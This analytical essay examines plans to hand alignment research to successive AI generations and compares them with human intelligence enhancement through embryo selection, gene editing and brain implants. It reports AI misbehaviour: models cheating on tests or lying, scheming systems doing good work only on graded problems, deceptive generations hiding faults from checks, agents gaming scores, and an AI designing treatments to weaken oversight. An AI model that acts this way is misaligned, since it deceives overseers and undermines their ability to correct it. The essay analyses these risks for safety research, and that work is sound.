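In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that alignment increasingly looks solvable, but he also lists warning signs from early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

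An upward trend is encouraging for the plan, which would have little chance of working if each generation were less aligned than the last. But the trend comes from systems that people can still mostly judge. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted by Transformer, thinks that good behaviour in chatbots and limited assistants is very little evidence of how AI will behave when it is much more capable and independent.

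### Which research to hand over first

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the most detailed defence of the plan. He aims for what Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that it might be possible even when building the superintelligence directly isn't. Once the AI is built, people can still evaluate its research and step in when they see a problem.

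Carlsmith says people can evaluate either the research or whatever produced it, and usually do both. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence, because a superintelligence could easily make it up. A manager's review may catch a programmer's innocent mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the programmer is honest.

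Carlsmith would first automate the research that is easiest to evaluate. Some research only has to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people can test an idea by experiment. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. He wants AI to do a huge amount of experimental work first, much of it on better ways to evaluate the conceptual work.

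For example, suppose people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which gives them some idea of how it would do on level 3. This won't work with a scheming model, which could choose to do good work only on the problems people can grade. Carlsmith hopes that scheming won't arise or that people will detect and prevent it. His other option is to get good research out of AI systems that are scheming, which he finds quite scary.

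### How honest agents could produce a misleading safety case

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute assume that none of the agents is scheming. They argue that people could still end up with a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe, because alignment research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

One such task is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

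People can also combine sound studies wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the new agents are scheming. Each paper reports a test that scheming agents pass half the time and other agents always pass. If the tests are independent and the agents pass all ten, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that every agent would pass every test if it were. The probability then falls only to about 2.5%, so someone who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

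Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Training agents to win people's approval leaves in place the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as storing a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. Copies of one model share more blind spots than a group of people does, and they can write papers faster than people can review them. Agents may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

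Scientists can often correct a bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But people might discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Carlsmith's essay gives a partial reply. The automated researchers he has in mind need only match the best human experts, whose work people evaluate all the time. Companies also want AI to do good research in fields such as biology, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. He concedes that mistakes usually do less harm in other fields, and that people often have better evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work.

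Bowkis and colleagues argue that research done by AI could contain errors that are harder to find than those in human research, but they don't measure how often it does. They propose testing this by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. They also discuss two ways of training agents to make better judgements. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods for combining the answers don't properly handle evidence that rests on shared assumptions.

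### Can people judge work they couldn't do?

johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, thinks the main problem is the ignorance of the people who commission the research. He illustrates this with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, and a better expert wouldn't help.

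Like the novice in Goldman's example, such clients can't easily tell which expert to trust. They may also misunderstand what a real expert tells them, or not notice that the work has failed, in which case they won't try to fix it.

johnswentworth gives the example of someone who asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague looks at the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. The boss has ruled out deception and missed an honest error.

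One commenter replied that this proves too much, because most office jobs consist of intellectual work that somebody else has outsourced. A later review said the post neglects the main hope behind outsourcing, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer thought some outsourcing could work if people went slowly and had strong safeguards against deception, but added that nobody yet knows how to build these safeguards. Another reader said that people with a reliable way to verify solutions can use it on an AI's proposal, and that without one they can't trust a human's proposal either.

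The last reply is correct, but people who do research themselves also learn what can go wrong, which helps them develop ways to verify research. This supports johnswentworth's advice that anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI should become more expert in it first. He thinks even partial understanding would help. A gradual handover makes the advice harder to follow, because people who delegate more research each year get less practice at it.

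### How failures add up along the chain

Suppose that the first generation of AI is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy generation produces a trustworthy successor with probability 0.95. If nothing repairs an untrustworthy generation, the chance that the AI is still trustworthy after ten handovers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To keep that chance at 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

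Now suppose that outside checks restore an unsound generation with probability *r* at each step. If *s* is the probability that the present generation is sound, the probability for the next one is

0.95*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)

In the long run this settles at the value where it equals *s*, which is

*s* = *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.05)

| Chance that checks restore an unsound generation (*r*) | Sound after 10 steps | Sound after 50 steps | Sound in the long run |
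|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

A chain of AI generations can continue indefinitely without getting worse if the outside checks are good, but with poor checks it does only slightly better over ten steps than a chain with no outside checks.

A few early successes would tell people little about how reliable each step is. If each step were 95% reliable, there would be a 77% chance of five sound successors in a row. If each were 99% reliable, the chance would be 95%. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover might seem fine at first, making complacency easy.

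The calculation's most important omission is that a deceptive generation may lower *r* by hiding its faults from the checks. Suppose that one failure in five produces a deceptive generation and the rest produce honest but flawed ones. Suppose also that the checks at each step restore 50% of the flawed honest generations but only 2% of the deceptive ones. After ten steps, the chain has an 85% chance of being sound, an 8% chance of being deceptive and a 7% chance of being honest but flawed. In the long run, the chance of soundness falls to 63% and the chance of deception rises to 32%. Deception arises less often than honest failure but becomes more common over time because the checks seldom correct it.

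The calculation also ignores the harm an unsound generation could do before anyone restores it. Whatever the value of *r*, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten successors is unsound. If even one could do irreversible damage, the checks would have to catch it before the developer put it to work.

The figure of 0.95 is invented, and the real one could change from step to step. It would rise if each generation were better at safety research than the last, and fall if new systems became harder to assess. Faster progress would leave less time for outside checks, and METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before. Trustworthiness may also decline gradually. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully could turn into "make your work look carefully checked".

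### Agents that reduced known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on work that the plan would give them early on. They chose ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model:

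1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then described a new training method in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety tests, whose questions the agent couldn't see. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

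The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, counted as half. The evaluator combined the results so that a method had to improve the score on every test to get more than zero overall.

For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the agents hadn't been told about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. But the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results.

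People could measure some of this success without relying on an AI's judgement. Fixed rules scored the tests of general ability and some of the safety tests, but language models graded the other safety tests. In a further set of audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the situations, talked to the trained model and judged its behaviour. The ability tests could rule out only large losses. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

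The reported rate of cheating also depends on AI. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so it was judging agents built on itself. Bias or deception could mean the true rate is higher than reported, although Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

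One of their experiments resembles a step in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some of its alignment training but not most of it. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. But an AI conducted and graded the audit, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same score. People had also chosen the ten faults in advance. In a real handover, nobody might have a test for the dangerous fault, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would then have nothing to improve.

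### AI research that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that have no automatic score, taken from two research papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the characters that language models can take on. The other was about how to detect changes in the data received by models that work with tables.

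Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and additional computing power for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. In the project on changed data, an agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signals existed. The human reviewer called this a huge leap. An agent could make the same mistake in a safety assessment if it ran a few weak tests for scheming, found no evidence of it, and concluded that the model wasn't scheming.

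AI reviewers found many of the problems the experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, though it was more lenient than the experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected good papers too.

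Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Agents working under them did so five times, and the main agents caught it each time. The failures therefore seem to have been honest, as in the scenario Bowkis and colleagues describe. But the experts spotted them easily, so although the experiment shows that agents can do poor research, it doesn't show that their poor research can look good.

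In this study, people gave the final verdict, not an AI. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when it attempted one of the questions. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

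The reviewers could judge the papers so well because they had already spent months on the same questions. Developers could test each new generation of AI in the same way, by having people secretly answer some of the questions first. This test would be better at catching honest errors than at catching deception, and it would take a lot of expert time. It would also work only for questions that people can answer, but in the later stages of the handover the agents would be working on questions that people can't.

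## Does biological enhancement escape the circle?

The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could reject the agents' papers because they understood the questions better than the agents did. Advocates of biological enhancement want to make people more intelligent so that they keep this advantage as AI improves.

An overseer with an enhanced brain would use their own judgement instead of relying on the system they oversee. Their neurons share no training data, design or aims with a language model. If they could judge the system without help, the first premise of the argument would be false and they wouldn't need an AI assistant.

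### What the advocates hope for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, explains why they would then want smarter people. They think today's researchers are like alchemists, who couldn't tell the feeling of understanding how to make gold from actually understanding it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and might expect an idea to work only when it would.

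Yudkowsky and Soares see why researchers want AI to do this work instead, but they argue that an AI able to solve the problem would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its proposals. By contrast, they write, "Humans come 'pre-aligned' in a way that AIs don't". *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and have some chance of telling who is kind.

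Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) has a more ambitious target. The goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance, so probably nobody alive has. Benson-Tilsen writes of this project, "It is my conviction that this is the only way forward for humanity." The overview also has a long list of things that wouldn't be enough, and its whole entry for large language models is "no".

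### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects from the DNA and test results of large groups of people. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

How much they gain on average depends on two numbers:

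expected gain = *e* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *e* is how many standard deviations above their average the best embryo is likely to be. If the predictions follow a bell curve, *e* is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Going from five embryos to ten therefore raises the gain by only about a third, while doubling *s* doubles it.

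Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered what advances in genetics might make possible. They assumed an *s* of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated that existing scores would give an average gain of about 2.5 points. A later analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives an upper limit of 6 points for selecting among ten embryos with an ideal score of this type.

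Nucleus Genomics, an American company, now claims to exceed that limit. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company announced a model in September that predicts a gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The benefit to parents is half that gap, because without selection they would expect an average embryo rather than the worst.

| Estimate | Implied *s* | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
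|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | about 2 | 2.5 | about 3 |
| *Science fictions* upper limit | about 3.9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Nucleus | about 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

These are averages, and individual families can do much worse. Karavani's team also tested height scores in 28 real families. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

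Parents can already buy such predictions. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer selection by polygenic score. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight's screening covers IQ. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, a full cycle typically costs between $50,000 and $200,000. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics shouldn't use the technology yet, and an advertising watchdog has told Nucleus to stop implying that it can identify the most intelligent embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, wants policymakers to consider a ban, with a possible later exception for serious late-onset diseases.

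Embryo selection is almost completely independent of the AI systems that overseers worry about. The polygenic scores used to select embryos can be misleading, for example because people with similar genes often live in similar circumstances. But this error is unintentional and unrelated to how an AI agent behaves, and researchers can reduce it by comparing siblings who grew up in the same home.

Even a gain of 11.5 points is too small, since it is only about a ninth of the 105 that tsvibt wants. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes might come from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which could make many more embryos available and allow several rounds of selection without waiting for children to grow up.

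The calculation in tsvibt's overview assumes a technique of this kind. If a score explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is a third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half the gain an otherwise average person would need to reach the target. The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

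### Gene editing with proteins an AI designed

Gene editing changes DNA directly instead of selecting among the variants that parents pass on. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short piece of RNA guides a protein to a matching DNA sequence, which the protein cuts. The cell's repair of the cut can disable a gene or let researchers insert a different sequence.

AI has already helped design the protein. Profluent, a Californian company, released an editor called OpenCRISPR-1 in 2024. Its researchers trained a language model on natural CRISPR proteins, had it generate new ones, and tested some of these in human cells. OpenCRISPR-1 differs from the standard protein in about 400 places along its chain, but it cut the intended sites about as well and made fewer cuts elsewhere.

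The researchers could find this out without trusting the model, by reading the cells' DNA before and after editing and counting the changes. This check is independent as long as the sequencing doesn't rely on the model that designed the editor. The model was also used only to generate protein sequences, not to judge whether another AI system was safe.

Editing for intelligence is a long way from this. A commenter in the 2023 thread *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimated that changing a few hundred places in a single cell's DNA, before an embryo develops, could produce someone more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, if researchers knew which variants caused higher intelligence. To enhance an adult, they would have to alter billions of brain cells. tsvibt considers two or three standard deviations an optimistic ceiling for adults, because the edits would not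 reach many cells, the editing tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Even for embryos, nobody yet knows how to give an engineered cell all the chemical settings it needs to develop normally.

### Implants that read the brain and implants that write to it

A brain-computer interface usually includes AI that works for as long as the person uses it. For example, an implant that restores speech works roughly like this:

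1. Surgeons place electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the muscles used in speaking.
2. The person tries to say sentences that appear on a screen, while a computer records the signals from nearby neurons.
3. A program called a decoder learns from these recordings which patterns go with which speech sounds.
4. When the person tries to say something new, the decoder gives each possible sound a probability, and a language model turns the sounds into likely words.

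In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with a paralysing disease could communicate this way with 97.5% of the words correct. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first put its implant into a person in January 2024. The implant has about 1,000 electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about moving.

In the last step of the speech decoder, a language model can influence what the person appears to say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer tries to say "unsafe" and the neural signals favour "unsafe" over "safe" by 3 to 2. If the language model assigns "safe" four times the probability of "unsafe" in that sentence, the combined odds are 8 to 3 for the wrong word. But the AI had no part in forming the overseer's verdict, and the overseer knows what they meant and can correct the error when they see or hear it.

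An implant that fed AI output into a person's thinking would remove this check, because the output would have helped form the intentions they would need to compare it with. In cyborgism that uses a screen, the user can at least see which words came from the model, but a person with this implant could not. An overseer with such an implant might be far more capable, but their judgement would always depend on the AI.

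No existing implant does this, though some companies hope to bring people and AI closer together. Musk has long described a merger with AI as Neuralink's distant goal. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced its plans in January 2026, with OpenAI among its investors. Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. If an implant ran OpenAI's models, anyone using it to oversee OpenAI's systems would depend on the developer more closely than METR's investigators did.

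tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for hard thinking, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output a brain could use in that way. An AI could perhaps learn to produce such output, but people would then understand even less of what it was doing. The overview is more hopeful about connecting brain regions to each other, or one person's brain to another's, which wouldn't need AI to supply any ideas. That might take more than a million connections within one brain, though, and present implants have fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

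### Using AI once and using it every time

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI built for biotechnology might speed up enhancement, so their way of escaping the circle could also depend on AI. But using AI to develop a treatment is different from using it to make every later judgment about AI.

If an AI designs a treatment, people can test it without relying on the AI's opinion by giving it to some volunteers and not others, then comparing the two groups' health and scores on tests with fixed answers. If the treatment works, the treated people will remain more intelligent even without the AI. An overseer who relies on an AI assistant to read transcripts, however, has to consider whether the assistant is being honest about each new one.

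| Route | What AI might do | How people can check it | Does AI take part in later verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Improve the score | Compare siblings' scores with their abilities | No |
| Gene editing | Design the editing protein | Read the DNA, then follow people's health and abilities | No |
| Implant for speech or movement | Translate signals into words or actions | The user compares the output with what they meant | Only in communicating them |
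| Implant that feeds AI output into thought | Supply ideas or judgements | The user may be unable to separate the AI's part from their own | Yes |

Tests on people have limits too. If a treatment raised IQ by 7 points, researchers would need about 70 treated and 70 untreated people to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. For a gain of 2.5 points, they would need about 560 in each group. With embryo selection, they would also have to wait until the children were old enough to test. City News Service reports that only hundreds of screened children existed worldwide in 2025. Most had wealthy parents, so researchers would learn little about the screening by comparing them with other children.

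A test also covers only what people think to measure. For example, a treatment could raise test scores but also make people more trusting, which would be a serious flaw in an overseer. An AI that wanted to weaken human oversight could try to design such a treatment, though it would need to predict the effects on personality better than any scientist can today. Volunteers could also take tests of trust and suspicion, preferably ones the AI hadn't helped write. So using AI even once leaves some room for deception, but people have years to look for harm and can stop giving the treatment.

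Enhanced people could also come to depend on AI in the same ways as anyone else. If an enhanced child learns about AI mostly from AI tutors, the child may pick up the tutors' blind spots. To be independent overseers, enhanced people would need to learn partly from other people and from their own experiments.

### Who would read the transcripts?

Greater intelligence helps more with material too hard for overseers to understand than with material too long for them to read. Someone who read ten novels a day, with full attention, would need almost three years to finish the Hugging Face transcripts. A hundred such people could do it in ten days. But if the amount of material doubled every year, a tenfold gain in reading speed would offset only a little over three years of growth.

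Enhanced overseers would therefore probably still use AI assistants, but they would be in a better position than METR's investigators because they could read any transcript and judge for themselves whether an assistant had described it correctly. By checking random samples, they could estimate how often it was wrong, even on material too hard for anyone to judge today. They would still have trouble with rare deception, which random samples can easily miss.

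Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reply. They want enhanced people to work out how to build a superintelligence by design, instead of checking the output of systems that nobody understands. Developers now grow their systems through training. If people understood how a system worked, they would have less need to read everything it wrote. This answers the objection only if AI development has stopped in the meantime. Otherwise, enhanced people would face far more AI output than exists today, much of it from systems already in use.

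### Two decades to grow up

Children selected as embryos need about 20 years before they can contribute to research. The oldest known screened children were just over five in 2025, so they will turn 20 around 2040, and the selection used for them was an early, weak form. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Beren (2025) expects that producing large numbers of much more intelligent people would take 15 to 30 years of development before the first births. Adding time for the children to grow up and do some years of research brings the total to at least 40 to 50 years. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, which makes this wait look even longer relative to AI development.

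tsvibt replies in *FAQ*, a post from 2026, that it still makes sense to start, because nobody can be sure when AI that outperforms people at everything will arrive. Suppose there is a 5% chance of it in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. If enhancement is ready to prevent a disaster after 40 years instead of 50, it helps in the cases where such AI arrives between those dates. Their probability is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. With a 10% chance each year it is about 1%, which tsvibt considers well worth having when human extinction is at stake.

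Under the same assumptions, this way out would be unreliable for overseers. With a 5% chance each year, the probability that enhancement that takes 40 years would be ready in time is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With a 10% chance, it is 1.5%. If governments could reduce the annual chance to 1%, the probability would rise to 67%. Enhancement is a reasonable long-term investment at any of these rates, but people could rely on it only if they also greatly slowed AI down.

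Yudkowsky and Soares, two leading advocates of enhancement, say on the If Anyone Builds It site that it can't work alongside an AI race, even if AI speeds up the biotechnology. Enhanced researchers would still need years or decades to solve the alignment problem. tsvibt adds in *FAQ* that a pause would be wasted if people didn't use it to prepare a more lasting solution.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but *FAQ* gives reasons why it might not be faster overall. Researchers can study living people to learn which genetic variants are associated with intelligence. They have no comparable data on treatments for adult brains, so they would have to try one treatment after another and wait months or years to see the effect of each. Animal tests are of little help because they don't show whether a treatment would improve human reasoning. tsvibt would probably switch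 to adult methods if someone funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Could smarter people make the problem harder?

Some enhanced people would work on making AI more capable. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), tsvibt lists ways this could increase the danger. Research that depends on difficult ideas would speed up more than regulation, which depends largely on slow explanation and negotiation. Very intelligent people may also find AI research especially attractive, and companies could pay them well to do it. AI systems would then become harder to oversee while their overseers became more capable.

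tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, had already given several replies. One is the reversal test, which asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. If it wouldn't, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence should help. Another is that building a dangerous AI takes fewer good ideas than building a safe one, so extra intelligence should favour safety. Smarter researchers might also see more clearly that their own work was dangerous.

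The reversal test is weaker than it looks because the effect of greater intelligence on safety depends on who becomes more intelligent and when. A general increase over a century could be good for safety even if a sudden increase among AI developers were disastrous. The second reply is more relevant to oversight, but it doesn't help if the less careful researchers finish first.

### Who judges the enhanced?

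If enhanced people are to judge AI for everyone else, everyone else has to decide whether to trust them. Beren thinks trusting them is harder than trusting AI. People are already known to seek power and status, and some are skilled at deceiving others. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning, test thousands of copies, and return it to an earlier state if they find a fault, none of which they can do with a person. A person also notices when someone tries to scan their brain, while an AI may not know that anyone is watching. If a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be plotting to take power, nobody could retrain them or switch them off.

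Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise intelligence slowly and put the researchers in a well-designed institution. They still think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Part of this disagreement is about scale. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of people somewhat beyond Einstein. Beren discusses IQs of 300 or more, in a population that could grow by ten million a year. Experience with ordinary people is a fairly good guide to the first group but a poor one to the second. tsvibt's target, an IQ of 205, is in between.

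Beren also counts the differences between enhanced people as a disadvantage, because a developer has to align an AI model only once and can then copy it. For oversight, these differences are useful. Suppose each enhanced person has a 10% chance of being someone who would lie about an AI system for their own benefit. If five of them judge it independently, the chance that all five are liars is one in 100,000. Asking five copies of one model gives no such protection. Enhanced people who grew up in the same programme might share more faults, so it would be safer to draw overseers from many families and countries.

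Unenhanced people would have to judge enhanced overseers they can't fully understand, much as a novice has to choose between experts. But a dishonest enhanced overseer has no built-in reason to cover for an AI system, while a copy of that system might. The overseer would need another motive, such as a bribe or a plan to use the AI to gain power, and people have long experience of looking for such motives in judges and officials.

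Enhanced children would need 20 years to grow up, which would also give parents, teachers and friends time to see how they treated people long before they had any power over AI. A clever and patient deceiver could behave well all that time, but would have to start as a small child, before becoming good at deception.
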